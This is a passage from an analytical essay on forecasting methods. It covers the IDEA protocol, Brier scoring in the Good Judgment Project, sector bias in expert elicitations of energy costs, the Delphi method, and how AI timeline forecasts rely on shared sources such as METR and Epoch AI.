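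One trial on an artificial problem can't show that the method never works. But counting inconsistent items is a weakness, because it treats weak and strong evidence alike and ignores how likely each explanation was at the start. Forecasters can still use the matrix to find explanations they forgot to consider, and estimate the probabilities another way.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a way of collecting estimates from a group. Each person first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies within that range. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers. The group discusses its evidence and what the question means, but doesn't try to agree. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

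In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 measurable events on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages almost always beat individual forecasts, and estimates improved after discussion. Part of the improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which suggests some apparent disagreement about AI would also disappear if people first agreed on what "automated" means.

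Asking for the range before the best guess makes sense, because someone who gives a best guess first may anchor on it and set the range too narrow. The private second round also makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. NDTV mentions disagreement within the METR team, which METR could have used the protocol to report. Readers would have learned much more from an average and the spread of individual estimates than from a statement about what would not surprise METR. However, if all the participants rely on the same mistaken trend, averaging their estimates will not remove the error.

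### The Good Judgment Project

The largest tests of forecasting methods come from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions about world events. It scored them with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this can be written as:

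score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they say 70%, but 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90% or hedge at 50%.

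The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, so its comparisons are better evidence than most. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training on base rates, common biases and averaging different estimates improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of the four years. If untrained forecasters had an average score of 0.20, trained ones would have scored about 0.18 or 0.19. This gain is small, but the training took less than an hour.

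Working in teams helped more. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. The project then put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. They continued to do well, which is evidence of skill, since people who had only been lucky would have fallen back towards the average.

Most of the forecasting questions resolved within a year, so nobody knows whether an hour of training would improve a 20-year forecast by 10%, or at all. Good forecasters also get much of their advantage from updating as news arrives, which doesn't help a government that has to commit to a plan today. And a strong record on world events does not guarantee accuracy about AI, since superforecasters underestimated its progress in mathematics.

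### Turning a scenario into questions

Before a scenario can be given a Brier score, its author has to turn claims such as "AI begins to transform research in 2027" into indicators, each with a threshold, a deadline, a named data source and a probability. One indicator might be that by 30 June 2027 an outside evaluator with access to internal data will estimate that some AI company is progressing at least 2.5 times as fast as it did before October 2025.

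An indicator is useful if it is much more likely under one scenario than under its rivals. Suppose a reader thinks a fast scenario and a slow one are equally likely, and an indicator has a 70% chance of occurring under the fast scenario and a 20% chance under the slow one. If it occurs, the reader's probability for the fast scenario should rise from 50% to 78%. If it doesn't, that probability should fall to 27%. Growth in an AI company's revenue might instead have a 90% chance under the fast scenario and an 80% chance under the slow one. Observing that growth would raise the reader's probability from 50% to only 53%, so a scenario can get many such predictions right without becoming much more credible.

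Anthropic's redactions show why the source of data matters. A company could prevent the first indicator from resolving by refusing to give evaluators access. The author can add a similar indicator based on the scores of publicly released models. This indicator would measure research speed less directly, but it wouldn't depend on a company's permission.

The author should also choose the scoring rule in advance. The overall grade for AI 2027 depended heavily on how Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged the results, and a less scrupulous author could pick whichever method gave the forecast the best grade. Forecasts that apply only if nobody slows AI development also need to define a slowdown in advance. Otherwise, an author whose prediction doesn't come true by the forecast date can blame any two-week pause in training.

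## Whether experts and sources from several sectors reduce bias

Organisers who invite people from companies, universities, government and civil society usually hope that the participants' biases will cancel out. This can happen only if the sectors are biased in different directions. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from energy, where experts from several sectors have forecast the same costs.

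### Who expects cheap nuclear power

In an expert elicitation, researchers question specialists one at a time and ask for a range as well as a best guess. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three elicitations in which 67 American and European experts estimated the cost of building a nuclear plant in 2030. It compared experts' estimates across sectors after adjusting for the type of reactor, the level of public research funding, and whether the expert worked in the United States or the European Union.

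Industry experts gave cost estimates about 37% higher than academics did, and experts from public bodies gave estimates about 15% higher. The main statistical model measured these gaps as differences in the logarithm of cost, 0.312 for industry (e^0.312 ≈ 1.37) and 0.141 for public bodies (e^0.141 ≈ 1.15). Approximating the gaps as 32% and 14% understates them. If an academic expected a plant to cost $4,000 per kilowatt of capacity, a comparable public-sector expert would expect about $4,600 and an industry expert about $5,500.

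Industry experts expected nuclear power to cost more than academics did. Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more than academics do about the costs of labour, materials, licences and permits. That is plausible, though a company that hopes for subsidies might also have a motive to call nuclear power expensive. Someone who guessed each sector's bias from its commercial interests would probably have expected industry to be the most optimistic, and would have corrected the estimates in the wrong direction.

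The sector gap is no larger than some differences within sectors. Funding, reactor type, sector and continent together explained only about 23% of the variation in the estimates, but adding a separate term for each expert raised this to 62%. Much of the disagreement was therefore between individuals, so if an organiser invites one person from each of the three sectors, their answers will reflect their own views more than their sectors'.

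American experts' cost estimates were about 20% lower than those of European experts. Anadón and her co-authors think this may be because Europe had more recently built plants and gone over budget. But each group estimated costs for its own region, so plants may really be cheaper to build in the United States.

Seventeen of the participants later met to discuss the reasons for their answers, but only a few then changed their answers, even marginally. Nobody can yet say which sector's forecasts were most accurate, because they are for 2030.

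### Solar power and the width of ranges

The sector gap did not appear when much the same team studied solar power. Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, standardised five elicitations with 65 experts and found that neither sector nor nationality affected the central cost estimates. Their main analysis used only 39 of the experts, so it could have missed a modest difference. Experts may also agree more across sectors about solar power than about nuclear power because solar panels are mass-produced and their prices are public, whereas few companies have recently built a nuclear plant.

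Sectors may also differ in how sure they are. Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, measured this as:

uncertainty range = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / median

Nemet and colleagues used 16 elicitations with 169 experts on nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. They found that academics and public-sector experts generally gave wider uncertainty ranges than people in companies. For example, suppose an expert thinks a plant will most likely cost $4,000 per kilowatt, with a 10% chance of less than $3,000 and a 10% chance of more than $6,000. The expert's uncertainty range is the $3,000 gap between the low and high figures divided by $4,000, or 0.75.

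Before peer review, the paper reported that academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of company experts. This difference came mostly from nuclear power, where the gap was about 21%. For the other four technologies, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the nuclear result is fragile, because Anadón and colleagues had used overlapping data and found no clear difference in ranges between sectors, and the slight difference they found was in the opposite direction.

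The width of experts' ranges varied more with how they were asked than with their sector. Experts gave ranges 33% wider in person than online or by post, almost three times the average gap between academics and companies. Nemet and colleagues suggest that a good interviewer pushes people to consider extremes, but they add that experts who agree to an interview might already think more broadly. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not assign experts to interviews at random.

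No sector was consistently the most optimistic about the best case, either. Academics gave lower best-case costs than company experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, but higher ones for biofuels, so an organiser can't apply the same correction for academic optimism to every technology.

### Experts against actual costs

None of these studies shows that a mixed panel forecasts better, because they compared opinions only with each other. Wider ranges would be an improvement if experts are overconfident, and *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that they often are. In reviews of old forecasts, actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often.

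In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked experts' forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies against the actual costs. They did the same for the forecasts that simple models would have made from the data available at the time. The models extended the past relationship between cost and either time or cumulative production. The models' forecast ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

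CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre linked to one of the study's authors, adds that the models' medians were closer than the experts' to actual costs for five of the six technologies. But both experts and models overestimated costs for five of the six. Averaging their forecasts would not have removed this error because both were too high. Meng and her co-authors think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and market forces, that neither method had anticipated.

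The paper compared experts with models rather than one sector with another, and its forecasts reached no more than ten years ahead. Six technologies are too few to show that models usually beat experts, as the paper cautions. But the result shows that forecasters can share a large error even when they use quite different methods.

Wind power costs also fell much faster after 2015 than experts surveyed that year had predicted. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs about 50% lower than those surveyed in 2015 had. Including more sectors in the 2015 panel would have made its forecasts more accurate only if the added people had expected costs to fall faster.

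Changing what experts are asked may help more than changing who is on the panel. In a 2024 study, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex each component's design was and how much it needed customising, rather than to estimate costs. They then estimated future costs from how quickly costs had fallen for past technologies with similar ratings. For wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. This overlap may overstate the method's accuracy, because the team already knew the actual costs and wide ranges overlap with the truth more easily than narrow ones.

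### The Delphi method

Organisers who want several sectors to influence one another without a meeting often use the Delphi method. RAND researchers developed it with the US Air Force in the 1950s. *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation*, a European Commission report (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo et al., 2023), identifies its main features as a structured questionnaire, anonymity, and repeated rounds with feedback.

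In a typical exercise, the organisers write statements about the future, such as "most software companies will use AI to write all their code", and ask when each will come true. They then show participants a summary of everyone's answers, often with the reasons people gave, without names, and ask again. Most exercises have two rounds. Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a government official can disagree with a company's chief scientist without embarrassment.

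Anonymity doesn't remove all social pressure, since participants still see where the majority stands. *Expert judgements about RDD and the future of nuclear energy*, by the team behind two of the three nuclear surveys, warned that a few experts can distort the result of a group method such as Delphi. The team therefore questioned its experts separately before inviting them to a meeting.

A Delphi exercise can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. If five people forecast AGI in 2030, 2034, 2040, 2048 and 2060, the median is 2040. Suppose everyone moves halfway towards it in the second round, giving 2035, 2037, 2040, 2044 and 2050. The range shrinks from 30 years to 15, but the median stays at 2040. If AGI arrives in 2032, the median is eight years too late in both rounds. The median improves only if people on the wrong side of the truth move further than people who were already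 close to it, which may happen if the best-informed participants give good reasons for their forecasts and don't change them.

Recruiting by nomination can undo the benefits of a mixed panel. Organisers commonly ask a few experts to nominate others, and people tend to nominate colleagues they respect, who often share their views. Organisers can require nominees from several sectors, but a company researcher and a professor who once worked in the same laboratory may still think alike.

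People also decline to take part or drop out. For an American study of future food technology, the organisers identified 61 experts from the private and public sectors, but only 13 agreed to participate. South Korea's latest national exercise, which covered 241 technologies expected by 2045, had 2,147 respondents in its first round and 1,617 in its second, about a quarter fewer. If people with unusual views left more often, the remaining answers would converge even if nobody had changed their mind.

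Dannemand Andersen and colleagues say that organisers can reduce bias by including experts with varied knowledge and backgrounds. As evidence of bias, they cite a 2004 study by Tichy, which found that over-optimism was strongest among people who rated themselves as top experts. That result is a reason to include some people who know a subject less well, although those who know it best may be right to be optimistic.

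The Commission report cites only the review by Bonaccorsi and colleagues to support using panels from several sectors, and that review did not test whether such panels forecast more accurately. The report therefore repeats a sensible hypothesis without adding evidence for it. A direct test would randomly assign experts to single-sector and mixed Delphi panels, give both the same questions, and score their forecasts a few years later.

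### Groups of AI forecasters

Comparisons of AI forecasters mostly divide people by expertise rather than by sector. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), experts, superforecasters and the public gave almost the same forecast for time horizons at the end of 2026, so combining the groups gives nearly the same forecast as using any one of them. All three groups expected progress to slow sharply, and if they were wrong, the combined forecast has the same bias.

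Their dates for an eight-hour time horizon were much further apart. The three medians average about 2032, but leaving out the public, who gave the latest date, brings the average to 2029. The choice of groups therefore affects the forecast, but no one can tell which choice is best until AI reaches that horizon.

LEAP's organisers could also compare forecasts from experts in different sectors, but they would have to score each sector's short-term forecasts to tell whether differences came from bias or better information.

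In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts gave AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad an 8.6% chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, for Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95 (lower is better). Averaging the two probabilities gives 5.5%, which scores 0.89, so mixing the groups would have improved on the superforecasters' forecast but worsened the experts'.

In the survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected advanced AI early scored about as well as those who expected it late. Neither that survey nor the tournament shows whether forecasters from companies, universities, government or civil society are the most accurate about AI.

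Sarma and colleagues recommend recruiting experts from more disciplines, including econometrics, cognitive science and the history of technology. They think these experts could expose blind spots, and that decision-makers need a consensus less than they need to know what experts disagree about. This is a good reason to invite a historian even if her forecast of when AGI will arrive is no more accurate than an engineer's. She may point out, for example, that factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and others can then check whether their forecasts allow for a similar delay.

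### When mixing groups helps

Averaging two forecasts helps mainly when the truth lies between them. Suppose academics expect a nuclear plant to cost $4,000 per kilowatt and industry experts expect $5,500, for an average of $4,750. The table shows how far each forecast would miss for three possible outcomes.

| Actual cost | Academics miss by | Industry misses by | Average misses by |
|---|---|---|---|
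| $4,800 | $800 | $700 | $50 |
| $3,500 | $500 | $2,000 | $1,250 |
| $7,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 | $2,250 |

If the plant costs $4,800, the two groups' errors have opposite signs and mostly cancel. If it costs $3,500 or $7,000, both groups err in the same direction, and the error of their average is the mean of their two errors. That is smaller than the worse group's error and larger than the better group's. Averaging therefore still protects an organiser who doesn't know which group is better from relying on the worse one, but it doesn't remove the error the groups share.

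The energy forecasts scored in 2019 and the tournament's forecasts of AI progress both fit this second pattern. Expert and model forecasts of energy costs were mostly too high, while AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's chances of success. Errors in a mixed group cancel only if some members err in the opposite direction, and drawing members from different sectors doesn't guarantee that.

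Mixing experts from several sectors can do harm if organisers already know that one group has a conflict of interest and a poor record. In Michaely and Womack's study of share recommendations, an investor who gave all 214 recommendations equal weight would have beaten similar shares by about 3.5% over the next year, while one who ignored the underwriters' recommendations would have beaten them by 13.1%.

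Excluding a sector with a stake in the outcome can also discard information. The Centre for Future Generations left people from industry out of its expert panel. If the nuclear researchers had done the same, their average cost estimate would have been about 6% lower, because industry experts expected the highest costs. An organiser can instead keep such a group on the panel, publish its answers separately and show how the result changes without it.

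Even a well-chosen mix of sectors has little effect on a forecast if one sector supplies most of the experts. Suppose 90 academics give an average date for AGI of 2045, and ten company researchers give an average of 2031. Weighting everyone equally gives late 2043, close to the academics' answer. Weighting the two sectors equally gives 2038, but each company researcher then counts nine times as much as each academic, which could make the forecast worse if all ten come from the same laboratory. Organisers should publish both results, since it isn't obvious which is right.

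### Reports that rest on the same data

A reader who can't organise a panel may try to reduce bias by reading reports from several sectors. This works less well if the reports rely on the same sources. The table shows some of the sources behind well-known AI forecasts and the reports they draw on.

| Document | Who produced it | Some of its main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's timeline model | Non-profit and a forecasting company | METR's time horizons and research benchmark |
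| Five scenarios for advanced AI | Centre for Future Generations, a think tank | Epoch AI's work on how AI systems scale |
| Review of AGI forecasting | Sarma and colleagues at RAND | METR's measurements, Metaculus, AI Impacts' survey |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed | METR, a non-profit | Anthropic's internal data and its version of Epoch AI's index |
| November 2026 timelines update | The AI 2027 team | METR's assessment and other data from Anthropic |

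These five documents come from at least four institutions, but several rely on METR, Epoch AI or Anthropic. The last two are linked, because one non-profit based an estimate on Anthropic's data and another based a forecast on that estimate. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, the estimate and the forecast may be wrong too, even though both come from non-profits.

A non-profit's own dataset may still depend on a company. For example, OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath. The label "civil society" describes only who published a measurement, so readers also need to check who paid for it and who supplied the data.

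Scenario writers share ideas as well as data. The Centre for Future Generations drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story in its early decisions about what to track, such as the availability of computing power and competition between organisations. It also got informal feedback from the AI 2027 project, and its staff met regularly with other civil-society researchers to criticise one another's scenarios. Such criticism catches mistakes, but it can also lead several groups to treat the same questions as important, so their agreement about what matters is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

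Forecasters from different sectors can make the same error if they rely on the same dataset. Suppose time horizons double every four months on METR's tests but every six months on real work. Growing from 16 hours to a working year takes about seven doublings, or 28 months at the measured rate and 42 months at the true one. A company, a think tank and a government agency that all used METR's rate would each forecast a date 14 months too early, and their agreement might persuade a reader that the date is reliable.

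Reading several reports still helps somewhat when they share data. Suppose each report's error comes partly from its data, typically three years, and partly from its authors' interpretation, typically four. A single report then has a typical error of five years. Averaging four reports with separate data and unrelated errors reduces this to 2.5 years. If all four use the same data, averaging reduces only the errors of interpretation, and the typical error is √(3² + 4²/4), or about 3.6 years. Critics found mistakes in AI 2027's timeline model mostly by examining its assumptions and code, without collecting new data.

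Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, and argue that a shift towards earlier dates in all of them strengthens the signal. It probably does, but less than it would if the methods were fully independent, because forecasters can see each other's work. A person who answers a survey may have read a forecast on Metaculus, and a Metaculus user may have adjusted that forecast after seeing a chart from METR. The review also recommends that METR, Epoch AI and Metaculus expand their tracking. Better data from these organisations should make forecasts more accurate, but would also make more forecasts depend on the same sources.

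Funders could reduce this dependence by paying a second team to measure the same thing with different tasks. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluate AI models, and they would add the most independence by writing their own tests instead of reusing METR's. But they could not independently measure the pace of research inside a company without that company's cooperation.

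A reader can check whether forecasts rely on the same sources by setting aside one dataset at a time. Without METR's time horizons, AI 2027's original timeline model has almost nothing to extend, but the Centre for Future Generations could still build its five scenarios. Without Anthropic's internal data, the November update loses the main support for its faster dates. If a conclusion depends on one dataset, more reports based on that dataset will not make it much more reliable.
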